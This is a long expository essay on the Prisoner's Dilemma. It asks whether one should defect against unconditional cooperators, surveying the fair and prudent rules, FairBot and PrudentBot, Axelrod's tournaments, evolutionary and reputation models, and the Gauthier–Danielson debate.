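# Fairness and prudence in the Prisoner's Dilemma: whether to cooperate with those who cooperate unconditionally

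## The game, the unconditional cooperator and the two rules

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried out a game of this form on two colleagues in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners that gave the game its name.

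Most of the literature on the game asks how players can escape mutual defection. A smaller dispute concerns how to treat the unconditional cooperator, a player who cooperates whatever the other player does and whatever it expects the other player to do. One view is that you should cooperate in return. The opposing view is that you should defect, since it will cooperate anyway and you lose nothing by taking advantage of it. Philosophers began this argument while debating whether morality is rational, and it came up again when logicians and computer scientists wrote programs to play the game.

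### The payoffs

In Tucker's story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. They both serve medium sentences if both confess, and short ones if both stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. The legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, scored the outcomes from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst, and all the calculations below use his scores.

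| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 2, the other gets 2 | You get 0, the other gets 3 |
| You defect | You get 3, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

A second story, from the Stanford entry, makes the numbers easier to remember. Bill and Rose each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Suppose a cap is worth 1 to its present owner and 2 to the other person, and each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it away. If both give, each has a cap worth 2. If Rose keeps hers while Bill gives his, she has 3 and he has nothing. So a player who cooperates by giving away a cap always loses 1, and the other player gains 2.

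As the table shows, defecting gives you 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Because defecting gives you more in both cases, game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. This argument is strong because it doesn't require you to guess what the other player will do, or even to assume that they are rational. But it applies equally to both players, and if both follow it, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

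### When the other player's choice depends on yours

The dominance argument compares your two options while holding the other player's choice constant. This is the right comparison against an unconditional cooperator, whose choice really is constant. You get 3 if you defect and 2 if you cooperate.

Against some other opponents, cooperating brings more than defecting. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. The one with the later harvest must decide today whether to help his neighbour, who will decide tomorrow whether to return the help. Hume expected neither to help, since a neighbour whose corn is already in has nothing more to gain. But if the neighbour does whatever was done to him, the later farmer gets 2 by helping and 1 by refusing, so he should help. If the neighbour would help in any case, the later farmer again gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing.

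These two neighbours differ in whether their choices depend on yours. The other player's choice depends on yours if it would have been different had you chosen, or been disposed to choose, differently. Dispositions matter when players can see what kind of player they face before anyone moves. For example, in a source-code game, two programs play a single round and each can read the other's code first. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies get 2 each, but if a programmer adds even a comment to one of them, the other defects.

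The other player's choice can depend on yours to varying degrees. Let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates if you cooperate, and *b* the probability that it cooperates if you defect. Cooperating then earns you 2*a* on average, and defecting earns you 3*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 2*b*. So cooperating earns more only when *a* − *b* is greater than one half. For the neighbour who returns like for like, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so cooperating earns more (2 against 1). For an unconditional cooperator both are 1, and for an unconditional defector both are 0, so the difference is zero in either case and defecting earns more. Only the difference between *a* and *b* matters to the comparison, however often the other player cooperates. If it cooperates nine times in ten when you do and eight times in ten when you don't, defecting still earns more (2.6 against 1.8).

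How to interpret *a* and *b* has long been disputed. Suppose your opponent thinks so much like you that you will almost certainly make the same choice, although neither of you can influence the other. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) showed that this situation has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would decline a further thousand. If you treat your own choice as evidence about the other player's, you should cooperate when the two choices are likely enough to match. By Lewis's formula, the threshold is 75% for the payoffs used here, which is equivalent to *a* − *b* > ½. Lewis would defect however alike the two players were, because his choice has no effect on the other player's and defecting earns him one more point whatever the other player does.

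The disagreement between Lewis and his opponents does not affect the case of the unconditional cooperator, because your choice neither influences such a player nor gives you evidence about what it will do. Both sides would agree that defecting gets you 3 and cooperating gets you 2.

### The fair rule and the prudent rule

Two rules for playing the game differ on whether to take that extra point. The fair rule is to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with you, including unconditional cooperators. The prudent rule is to cooperate only with those whose cooperation depends on yours. Philipps illustrates the contrast with two merchants, neither of whom gives goods away. The fair merchant sells at a reasonable price to every customer, while the prudent merchant does so only for customers who bargain.

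| Opponent | Fair rule | Prudent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperates, gets 2 | Defects, gets 3 |
| Unconditional defector | Defects, gets 1 | Defects, gets 1 |
| A player with the same rule | Cooperates, gets 2 | Cooperates, gets 2 |
| A player with the other rule | Cooperates, gets 2 | Cooperates, gets 2 |

The rules differ only in the top row, where the other player cooperates unconditionally. Both rules defect against a defector. A fair player and a prudent player cooperate with each other, because the fair player would defect if the prudent player did, and a prudent player requires only that the other player's cooperation depend on its own.

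The third row needs justification, because if each player's move waits for the other's, two players with the same rule might never move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for the rules proposed by the philosophers David Gauthier and Peter Danielson, and reports that Danielson could build working approximations of both. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues later proved that the programs FairBot and PrudentBot, which decide by searching for proofs about their opponents, behave as the table shows.

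Against an unconditional cooperator, the prudent rule earns one point more than the fair rule. If one opponent in ten is an unconditional cooperator, the prudent rule therefore earns an average of a tenth of a point more per game. If none are, the two rules earn the same. The choice of rule affects the unconditional cooperator more, since it gets 2 points from a fair player and 0 from a prudent one.

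To exploit a player is to defect against it while it cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Both rules are unexploitable, so even a fair player never gets 0. When Barasz and colleagues complain that FairBot "wastes utility" on an unconditional cooperator, they mean the extra point it could have gained by defecting. Being unexploitable does not by itself ensure a good score. An unconditional defector is unexploitable too, and it gets only 1 against another unconditional defector.

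### Does it pay, is it wrong, and what should one build?

People arguing about the top row of the table tend to treat three questions as one: whether exploiting the unconditional cooperator benefits the exploiter, whether it is wrong, and which rule a designer should build.

Defecting against an unconditional cooperator earns one point more than cooperating, provided that the game is a single round, nobody else will react to what you did, and you can find out what sort of player you are facing without losing any points.

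The payoffs cannot settle whether it is wrong to defect against an unconditional cooperator. Suppose we include a player's concern for the other in the payoffs, by counting each of the other player's points as worth some fraction *w* of one of your own. Cooperating with an unconditional cooperator is then worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting is worth 3, so you will cooperate if *w* is above one half. With *w* that high, however, you will also prefer to cooperate with a defector (3*w* against 1 + *w*). Barasz and colleagues note in a footnote that, in general, enough concern for the other side changes the payoffs so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. The moral question is therefore whether fairness forbids taking the extra point when a player would still prefer it after all such concern has been counted. Philipps reviewed the exchange between Gauthier and Danielson and concluded that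 their attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed, though he took the arguments seriously because lawyers and politicians use similar ones.

A player faces one opponent, whereas a designer chooses a single rule to use against many. Danielson took this approach in *Artificial Morality*, where he built "moral robots" and entered them in tournaments against amoral competitors. No program can do best against every possible opponent because, as Barasz and colleagues observe, for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except that program. The choice of rule must therefore depend on which opponents are likely and how they treat exploiters.

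The answers can come apart. A designer might think exploitation harmless and still build the fair rule, because other players shun exploiters. Another might think it wrong to exploit people, and build the prudent rule for a setting in which every unconditional cooperator is a mere mechanism. (Barasz and colleagues suspect that sympathy for such mechanisms comes from treating them as people.)

### What it means to call a cooperator trusting

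In their case for FairBot, which they go on to reject, Barasz and colleagues describe it as cooperating with agents that "blindly trust it". "Trust" covers at least three different things here.

Some players cooperate because they expect cooperation in return. On what philosophers call risk-assessment views, trusting someone is just relying on them because you judge the risk to be low. Other views require more for trust. In the philosopher Annette Baier's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* discusses, you can betray someone only if they relied on your goodwill. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but doesn't betray anyone. On either view, a player who cooperates only because it expects cooperation is not an unconditional cooperator in the strict sense, because it would defect if it came to expect defection.

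Other players cooperate out of principle or kindness, and would do so even if they expected nothing back. These unconditional cooperators are not counting on their partner for anything, so it is a little odd to call them trusting. They seem to be rare, at least when cooperating costs a lot. In the experiment reported in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, participants played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and also stated what they expected their partner to do. Less altruistic participants cooperated while expecting defection in only 1.5% of their decisions, and more altruistic ones in 2.8%. The cost may explain much of this. Cooperating with a defector meant giving up €10, whereas the more altruistic participants gave away an average of €4 when they could divide €10 as they liked.

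A milder version of the same tendency may be more common. In *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2017) used a statistical model to separate reciprocity from a general bias towards cooperating. They found that this bias was stronger towards smiling partners than towards angry-looking ones.

Finally, some benefits have no attitude behind them. The program CooperateBot receives its opponent's code, ignores it and returns "cooperate". Something similar happens in nature when an animal acts for its own immediate gain and its group mates also benefit, for instance because a larger group is safer from predators. The review *Social modulation of decision-making* calls these by-product benefits.

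A kind person and CooperateBot are in the same row of the table, and a prudent player gets 3 from either. Whether it is right to treat them alike is a moral question. Much of the disagreement between defenders of the two rules comes from having different examples in mind.

### One round or many

Everything so far concerns a single round. Flood and Dresher's colleagues played a hundred, and they did not defect in every one. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, pointed out that this did not show that defecting in a game played once would be irrational. When the same players meet again, defecting in one round can lead the other player to defect in the next, so their later moves may depend on yours even though their move in the same round does not.

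Repetition also lets people cooperate in order to encourage cooperation later, which they could not do in a single round. Parents, for example, sometimes lend the car to a teenager who may well misuse it, hoping to encourage more responsible behaviour in future. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust.

Against an unconditional cooperator, the total gain from defecting grows with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, steady defection earns 30 and steady cooperation earns 20. Against a player who starts by cooperating and then copies your previous move, steady defection earns only 12 (3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while steady cooperation still earns 20. These two opponents behave identically as long as you keep cooperating. You can tell them apart only by defecting, unless you can read the other player's code or have watched it play someone else.

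## Repeated games and reputation: what unconditional cooperators do to a population, 1980 to 2018

Defecting to find out whether the other player cooperates unconditionally is risky, because the other player may retaliate. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments that gave a first idea of how risky it is. Biologists and mathematicians later studied what happens to a population whose members never defect to test each other, and so never exploit unconditional cooperators.

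### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists to write programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma over many rounds. The first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), had fourteen entries. Each played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. The program with the highest average score won. Axelrod scored the four outcomes 5, 3, 1 and 0, so exploiting a cooperator earned 2 points more than cooperating with it, compared with 1 point more in Philipps's scores.

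Tit for tat, a very short program by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Knowing how the first tournament had ended, 62 people sent in programs for the second, and a random program brought the field to 63. Tit for tat won again, as Axelrod reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

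Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect. The top eight programs in the first tournament were all nice, and so were fourteen of the top fifteen in the second. Two nice programs cooperate with each other in every round, so each earned 3 points a round from every other nice program. Tit for tat defects only after its opponent has, so it can tie with an opponent but never outscore it. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, point out that tit for tat came first without winning a single pairing.

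Against an unconditional cooperator in a repeated game, tit for tat has no defection to copy, so it cooperates throughout, as the fair rule requires. Games in the second tournament lasted 151 rounds on average, so a program that defected in every round against an unconditional cooperator would have earned about 300 points more per game than tit for tat.

### Programs that looked for weakness

Some entrants to the second tournament tried to detect opponents of this kind. Craig Feathers submitted a program called Tranquilizer. According to the description in Axelrod-Python, a software library of strategies for the repeated game, it tends to cooperate for the first dozen or two moves and then defects once. If the other player keeps cooperating, it defects more often, but as long as its own average score is at least 2.25 points a round, it never defects twice in a row or in more than a quarter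 of the rounds. Against an unconditional cooperator, defecting a quarter of the time earns 3.5 points a round instead of 3 and leaves the other player with 2.25.

David Gladstein's program, Tester, defects in the first round. If the other player ever defects, Tester cooperates once as an apology and plays tit for tat from then on. Otherwise it settles into defecting every second round, which earns it an average of 4 points a round against an unconditional cooperator.

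Tester loses only one point by probing tit for tat, since it gets 5 and 0 in the first two rounds instead of 3 and 3. But Tester finished 46th, and Tranquilizer was outside the top fifteen. Few opponents tolerated exploitation for long, and some punished a probe much more heavily than tit for tat does. The programs that tolerated it lost points too. Hilbe and colleagues mention that tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. It came 24th in the second, where Tester could defect against it every other round without provoking retaliation.

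Paul Harrington's entry, which came eighth, was the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, and it was also a prober. It played a version of tit for tat but added unprovoked defections, and made more of them as long as its opponent did not retaliate. Axelrod then simulated a long series of tournaments in which each program's numbers grew or shrank according to its score. Harrington's program became more numerous for about two hundred generations. By then the programs it could exploit were dying out, and it died out after them.

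Axelrod held the second tournament only once, with five games between each pair of programs. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to work on modern computers and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen that behaves much like tit for tat, but can escape from mutual retaliation, won another 31%. The probers did a little better than in 1980, with Tester in 36th place and Harrington's program in fifth.

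The results changed more when Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies, making a field of 272. Borufsen's program was now the best of the original entries, in 16th place, and tit for tat ranked lower. Researchers had trained eleven of the top sixteen strategies with learning algorithms instead of writing them by hand. The leading strategies cooperated with one another and, as far as Knight and colleagues could tell, succeeded partly by exploiting weaker ones. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* describes a related study of 195 strategies. The study's advice includes being a little envious, which Axelrod had advised against.

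So the probers did poorly in 1980 because of the field they played in. The programs in it cooperated in 75% of rounds on average, and many entrants had deliberately written something like tit for tat. Looking for the few opponents who don't retaliate loses points when most do, but it can gain points in a more mixed field.

### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

Suppose everyone in a population plays tit for tat and nobody makes mistakes. A newcomer who cooperates unconditionally earns exactly as much as everyone else, because nobody ever defects. In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common, whether by reproduction or by imitation. Since these two earn the same, the share of unconditional cooperators rises and falls by chance, which biologists call drift. In a population of *N* players, a single newcomer's strategy has a 1 in *N* chance of eventually taking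 over.

Defectors can spread through a population of unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players if enough of its members cooperate unconditionally. In ten-round games with Philipps's scores, a steady defector earns 30 from an unconditional cooperator and 12 from a tit-for-tat player, while the residents earn 20 from each other. If *x* is the share of unconditional cooperators, the defector averages 30*x* + 12(1 − *x*), which is more than 20 once *x* passes 4/9. With longer games the threshold approaches one half. Defectors die out below the threshold and spread above it, mainly at the expense of the unconditional cooperators, who earn nothing from a defector, whereas a tit-for-tat player earns 9 over ten rounds.

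Mistakes lower tit for tat's payoff against itself. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. Over a long game all four outcomes occur equally often, and each player averages 1.5. An unconditional cooperator doesn't retaliate, so its games with tit-for-tat players soon return to mutual cooperation and it averages close to 2. Selection therefore favours unconditional cooperators in a tit-for-tat population, where without mistakes they could spread only by chance.

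Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated average payoffs for very long games in which both players occasionally make mistakes. With Philipps's scores, and mistakes so rare that their direct effect on the scores is negligible, their formulas give the following points per round to the player named on the left. The last strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its move after earning 3 or 2 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0.

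| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against tit for tat | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Populations cycle from unconditional defectors to tit for tat to unconditional cooperators and back. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), a lone tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 had a 1.3% chance of displacing 99 unconditional defectors, slightly above the 1% expected by chance. Once tit for tat had taken over, unconditional cooperators easily invaded, and defectors then quickly undermined them. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak had found the same cycle in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005).

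How much time a population spends at each stage depends on the model. The 2007 paper by Imhof and colleagues assumes large populations, rare new strategies and occasional mistakes. In its model, tit for tat wins if its only competitor is unconditional defection. When unconditional cooperators are also present, the population ends up consisting almost entirely of defectors. The unconditional cooperators cause this only by giving defectors someone to exploit.

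This reason for exploiting unconditional cooperators differs from the prudent player's, which is to gain an extra point. If everyone exploited them, they would stay rare, and defectors would find it harder to get started. But the benefit goes to the whole population, and only over many generations, so a player in a single game has no reason to care about it. The benefit also doesn't arise for a designer whose programs keep the same rule however well their neighbours score.

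### Win-stay, lose-shift

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund drew attention to a rule that does keep unconditional cooperators rare. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), they simulated the evolution of a wide range of strategies, and one they called Pavlov, the win-stay, lose-shift rule in the table, did unexpectedly well. Pavlov starts by cooperating, and each later move depends only on its own last move and what that move earned.

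Two players who both use the rule recover quickly from a mistake. If one of them defects by accident, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the next round, the first player defects again because it did well, and the second switches to defection because it did badly, so both get 1. Both then switch back to cooperation.

Against an unconditional cooperator the same rule works out very differently:

1. Both cooperate, and the win-stay player gets 2. It counts this as a win and goes on cooperating.
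2. It defects by accident and gets 3. This is also a win, so it defects again.
3. The other player cooperates as before, the win-stay player gets another 3, and it keeps defecting round after round.
4. Eventually someone makes another mistake. If the win-stay player cooperates by accident, it gets 2 and stays with cooperation. If the unconditional cooperator defects by accident, the win-stay player gets 1 and switches to cooperation. Either way they are back at step 1.

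A mistake by the unconditional cooperator can also start the exploitation. The win-stay player then gets 0, switches to defection, earns 3, and keeps defecting. Since any mistake by either player moves the pair between mutual cooperation and exploitation, they spend about equal time in each. The win-stay player averages 2.5 (halfway between 2 and 3) and the unconditional cooperator averages 1 (halfway between 2 and 0). By contrast, a tit-for-tat player who accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator gains one point, then returns to cooperation in the next round by copying the other player's move.

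Nothing in the rule refers to unconditional cooperators, and without mistakes it would cooperate with them forever. But it prevents them from spreading by drift, because they average a payoff of 1 in a population where everyone else averages 2.

The rule is more vulnerable to unconditional defectors. A win-stay player who meets one gets 0 for cooperating, switches, gets 1 for defecting, and switches again, so it cooperates every other round. The defector alternately gets 3 and 1. If *T* is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff from mutual defection, a lone defector averages (*T* + *P*)/2 and the residents average *R*. The rule therefore resists defectors only if (*T* + *P*)/2 < *R*.

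Philipps's scores don't meet this condition, because (3 + 1)/2 is 2, exactly what the residents earn. Mistakes then lower the residents' score more than the defector's. If each player makes a mistake with a small probability *e* in each round, the formulas of Imhof and colleagues give the defector about 2 − *e* and the residents about 2 − 3*e*. Axelrod's scores don't meet the condition either, since (5 + 1)/2 is 3, which is again what the residents earn.

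The ratio of the benefit of cooperating to its cost would have to change. It is 2 for Bill and Rose's caps. Imhof and colleagues proved that when all four strategies in the table compete, win-stay, lose-shift takes over if the ratio is above 2, and unconditional defection does if it is below 2. In their calculations for a population of 10,000, the population consisted of defectors 92% of the time at a ratio of exactly 2. Win-stay, lose-shift had a share of 97% at a ratio of 2.5. Tit for tat never won, but it helped win-stay, lose-shift by breaking up populations of defectors. Without tit for tat, win-stay, lose-shift needed a ratio above 3 to take over, or higher if selection was strong.

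A rule can also deal with mistakes without exploiting anybody. Generous tit for tat is tit for tat that sometimes cooperates after a defection. Imhof and colleagues added a version that cooperates after one in ten defections. At a ratio of 2, it had a share of 67%, against 30% for defectors and 2% for win-stay, lose-shift. A version that cooperated after half of all defections had only 6%. So with payoffs like Philipps's, a fair rule with a little leniency did much better than win-stay, lose-shift, which exploits unconditional cooperators. Win-stay, lose-shift still won when cooperation was more valuable.

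All these results depend on which strategies the modellers include. Leaving out the unconditional cooperator, or adding tit for tat, can change which strategy wins. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) proposes principles for choosing strategies without bias, and starts from a model with only tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.

### Reputation

In the games discussed so far, only the player you defect against can respond. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) distinguish this direct reciprocity from indirect reciprocity, in which how people treat you depends on how you have treated others. An unconditional cooperator will never punish you for exploiting it, but under indirect reciprocity someone else may.

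In the usual model, people meet in pairs, and one of them can give something up to help the other. Everyone else hears what he did and judges him to be in good or bad standing. In 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa published work examining all 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging people and a rule for acting on those judgements. Eight of them kept cooperation high and could not be displaced by people who acted differently. These became known as the leading eight.

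Under each of the leading eight, you lose your own good standing if you refuse to help someone in good standing. Suppose that the helper gives up 1 and the person helped gains 2, as with the caps. If you refuse an unconditional cooperator in good standing, you keep 1, but you lose 2 if the next person who could have helped you hears about it and refuses. You therefore gain by refusing only if the chance of this happening is less than one half.

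The eight norms differ on what happens when someone in good standing helps a person in bad standing. Under four of them the helper keeps his good standing, and under the other four he loses it. Under stern judging, one of the stricter four, you are in good standing if you helped a person in good standing or refused to help one in bad standing, and in bad standing if you did the opposite. This is a third-party test, since people judge you by how you treated someone else.

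Unconditional cooperators do badly under this rule whenever the population includes defectors. An unconditional cooperator helps everyone, so after each meeting he has the same standing as the person he just helped. If a tenth of the people he meets are in bad standing, he will be in bad standing about a tenth of the time. During those periods, others can refuse him without losing their own standing, and they would lose it if they helped him.

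Stern judging and the prudent rule both allow people to defect against unconditional cooperators, but for different reasons. A prudent player defects because the other player's cooperation doesn't depend on his own, and he doesn't care whether that player has ever met a defector. Under stern judging, an unconditional cooperator loses good standing by helping people who exploit others. If he has just helped a decent person, he is entitled to help, and refusing him is an offence.

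Stern judging works only if people agree about who is in good standing. If a man helps a woman who you think is in bad standing and I think is in good standing, we will also disagree about him, and then about whoever helps or refuses him next. One mistaken report can therefore lead to many further disagreements. A norm that forgives people for helping defectors is less sensitive to such mistakes, and under it unconditional cooperators never lose their standing for being too kind.

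### Partners who can leave

An unconditional cooperator never retaliates, but he may still be able to leave. He cooperates in this round whatever you do, though your choice might affect whether he plays with you in the next. In Bill and Rose's game, someone without a partner keeps their own cap, worth 1. If Rose exploits Bill, she gets 3. If he then leaves and she needs one round to find a new partner, she averages 2 per round, the same as if she had kept cooperating with him. If she needs two rounds, she averages 1.67, less than she would have got by cooperating. Exploiting people who can leave is therefore worthwhile only when new victims are easy to find.

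Partner choice can also reward the cooperator. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, suggest that people help strangers partly because doing so helps them find cooperative partners for lasting relationships. They don't claim that this makes helping worthwhile in an anonymous game that is really played only once. In the simulations of *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015), agents cooperated 96% of the time over 10,000 generations. They still cooperated 96% of the time when each had only about one chance to give and one to receive per generation, so favours returned by the same partner can't explain the cooperation.

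These simulations show that partner choice supports cooperation in general. It is less clear whether it helps someone who cooperates with everybody. He attracts cooperators, but he attracts exploiters even more, and he does well only if he leaves the exploiters or if cooperators pair with him first.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues sorted the strategies for the repeated game by what they let the other player achieve. Two players who use the same partner strategy each get the payoff for mutual cooperation, and no opponent can average more than that against it. A rival strategy, such as unconditional defection, always earns at least as much as its opponent. Tit for tat is a partner strategy if the game is likely enough to continue. With Philipps's scores, the chance of another round must be more than one half. Win-stay, lose-shift can also be a partner strategy, but not with these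 scores, for the same reason that it fails to keep out defectors.

When an unconditional cooperator plays an opponent who also cooperates, both get the payoff for mutual cooperation, but an opponent who defects gets more. Hilbe and colleagues call unconditional cooperation submissive because it never earns more than its opponent.

The kind of strategy that does well matters to unconditional cooperators. Partner strategies are never the first to defect, so barring mistakes they don't exploit unconditional cooperators, but rivals do. One kind of rival, the extortioner, fixes its own gain over the mutual-defection score at, say, twice the other player's gain. The other player can do no better than to cooperate every time. With Philipps's scores, this extortioner defects against an unconditional cooperator in one round out of five, and averages 2.2 while the cooperator averages 1.6. This is much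 milder than constant defection, which leaves the cooperator with nothing.

In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, partner strategies did well when populations were large, mistakes were rare and cooperation brought large benefits, provided games lasted many rounds. Rivals did well in short games and in small populations, where outscoring the few other players matters more than getting a high score. Two rivals get stuck in mutual defection because neither cooperates first. A rule that exploits unconditional cooperators by defecting first therefore tends to do badly in the long run, once it mostly meets players like itself.

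Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, later found strategies with longer memories that are both partners and rivals. They cooperate fully with their own kind and never let an opponent come out ahead. These two properties do not stop a strategy from coming out ahead itself, so they are not enough to protect an unconditional cooperator after a mistake. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, used simulations to study the open question of whether such strategies would evolve.

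All these strategies respond only to past moves. A player who could recognise an unconditional cooperator before the first move could exploit it without risking retaliation from tit for tat.

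## Gauthier's conditional cooperator and Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, 1986 to 2002

The fair rule and the prudent rule both come from a debate about whether a selfish person has reason to be moral. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that such a person would adopt the fair rule. Peter Danielson accepted most of Gauthier's reasoning but thought it led to the prudent rule.

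### Constrained maximization

Gauthier assumes only that people want as much as they can get of whatever they value. They would all gain by accepting limits on how they pursue it, and he identifies morality with the limits they would agree on if they bargained rationally. Any such agreement has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each person does best by breaking it while everyone else keeps it. Thomas Hobbes's solution was a sovereign strong enough to punish cheats, but Gauthier wanted one that would work even where nobody punishes cheating.

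In repeated play, a player who uses tit for tat cooperates now in order to earn more later, and Philipps reports that Danielson regarded this as merely selfish. Gauthier and Danielson therefore looked for a reason to cooperate in a single round, where there is no future gain.

Gauthier proposes that people should change how they choose. A straightforward maximizer always takes the option that benefits him most in the circumstances. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those he expects to cooperate, provided this leaves him better off than if everyone defected, and defects against everyone else. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma this is the fair rule, and philosophers call a player who follows it a conditional cooperator.

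When two constrained maximizers meet, each could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting at the last moment. Each gives up that extra point, and in return other people are willing to cooperate with him. This works only if other people can tell that he is a constrained maximizer. Gauthier thought they usually can to some extent, and he described people as translucent, somewhere between transparent and opaque.

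How reliably constrained maximizers must recognise other people's dispositions depends on how common constrained maximizers are. Let *r* be their share of a population where everyone else is a straightforward maximizer. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other with probability *p*, cooperate and get 2 each. Otherwise they both defect and get 1 each. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, he is fooled with probability *q* and gets 0 while the other gets 3. Otherwise they both get 1. The constrained maximizer averages 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and the straightforward maximizer averages 1 + 2*rq*. So constrained maximizers do better on average when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*.

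Suppose constrained maximizers recognise each other nine times in ten and mistake straightforward maximizers for constrained ones twice in ten. If they make up half the population, their average payoff is 1.35 and that of straightforward maximizers is 1.2. If they make up only a tenth, the averages are 0.91 and 1.04. The two groups do equally well when constrained maximizers are two sevenths of the population. Gauthier's argument therefore gives a selfish person a reason to become a constrained maximizer if enough other people already are, but not to be among the first.

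### Danielson's amendment

A constrained maximizer also gives up a point against an unconditional cooperator. Against another constrained maximizer, his willingness to give up the point gets him 2 instead of 1. But an unconditional cooperator would have cooperated anyway, so the constrained maximizer gains nothing by giving up the point. Danielson saw this as a gap in Gauthier's argument. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he proposed the reciprocal cooperator, which follows the prudent rule and so exploits unconditional cooperators.

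The two rules require different information, as Philipps showed by arranging them in levels. At the lowest level, a player cooperates or defects unconditionally. A first-level rule gives a reply to each of those two moves, so there are four such rules, including the conditional cooperator's. A second-level rule gives a reply to each of the four first-level rules, so there are sixteen. The reciprocal cooperator's rule exists only at the second level, because it can treat two players differently even when both are about to cooperate. Gauthier's rule requires you to predict what the other player will do, and Danielson's also requires you to know what they would do if you were going to defect.

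Danielson wrote his players in the programming language Prolog, and they could recognise one another's strategies before moving. If they never make mistakes, the player on the left gets the following points in each pairing.

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
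| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom two rows, whose later counterparts are FairBot and PrudentBot, differ only in the first column. Reciprocal cooperators gain their advantage there from unconditional cooperators, but they drive those players out by giving them nothing.

Reciprocal cooperators displace conditional cooperators further when the population starts with more unconditional cooperators. Suppose, as evolutionary models usually do, that each type's share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the gap between its score and the average. If 10% of the population are unconditional cooperators, 1% are reciprocal and the rest are conditional, reciprocal cooperators end up with about 6%. If half are unconditional and 1% are reciprocal, reciprocal cooperators end up with about 35%. In both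 cases the process stops once the unconditional cooperators are gone, because the two remaining types score the same.

Reciprocal cooperators take over completely only if new unconditional cooperators keep arriving. If unconditional cooperators replaced a random tenth of the population each time the previous ones died out, the share of conditional cooperators would halve after about thirteen replacements.

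### "A Moral Monster?"

According to Philipps, Gauthier responded that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster". Danielson used the phrase, with a question mark, as a chapter title.

Gauthier's objection is understandable, because reciprocal cooperators leave the least dangerous people worst off. Unconditional cooperators have done nothing wrong, yet they get 0 from a reciprocal cooperator, while unconditional defectors get 1 and those who would have retaliated get 2.

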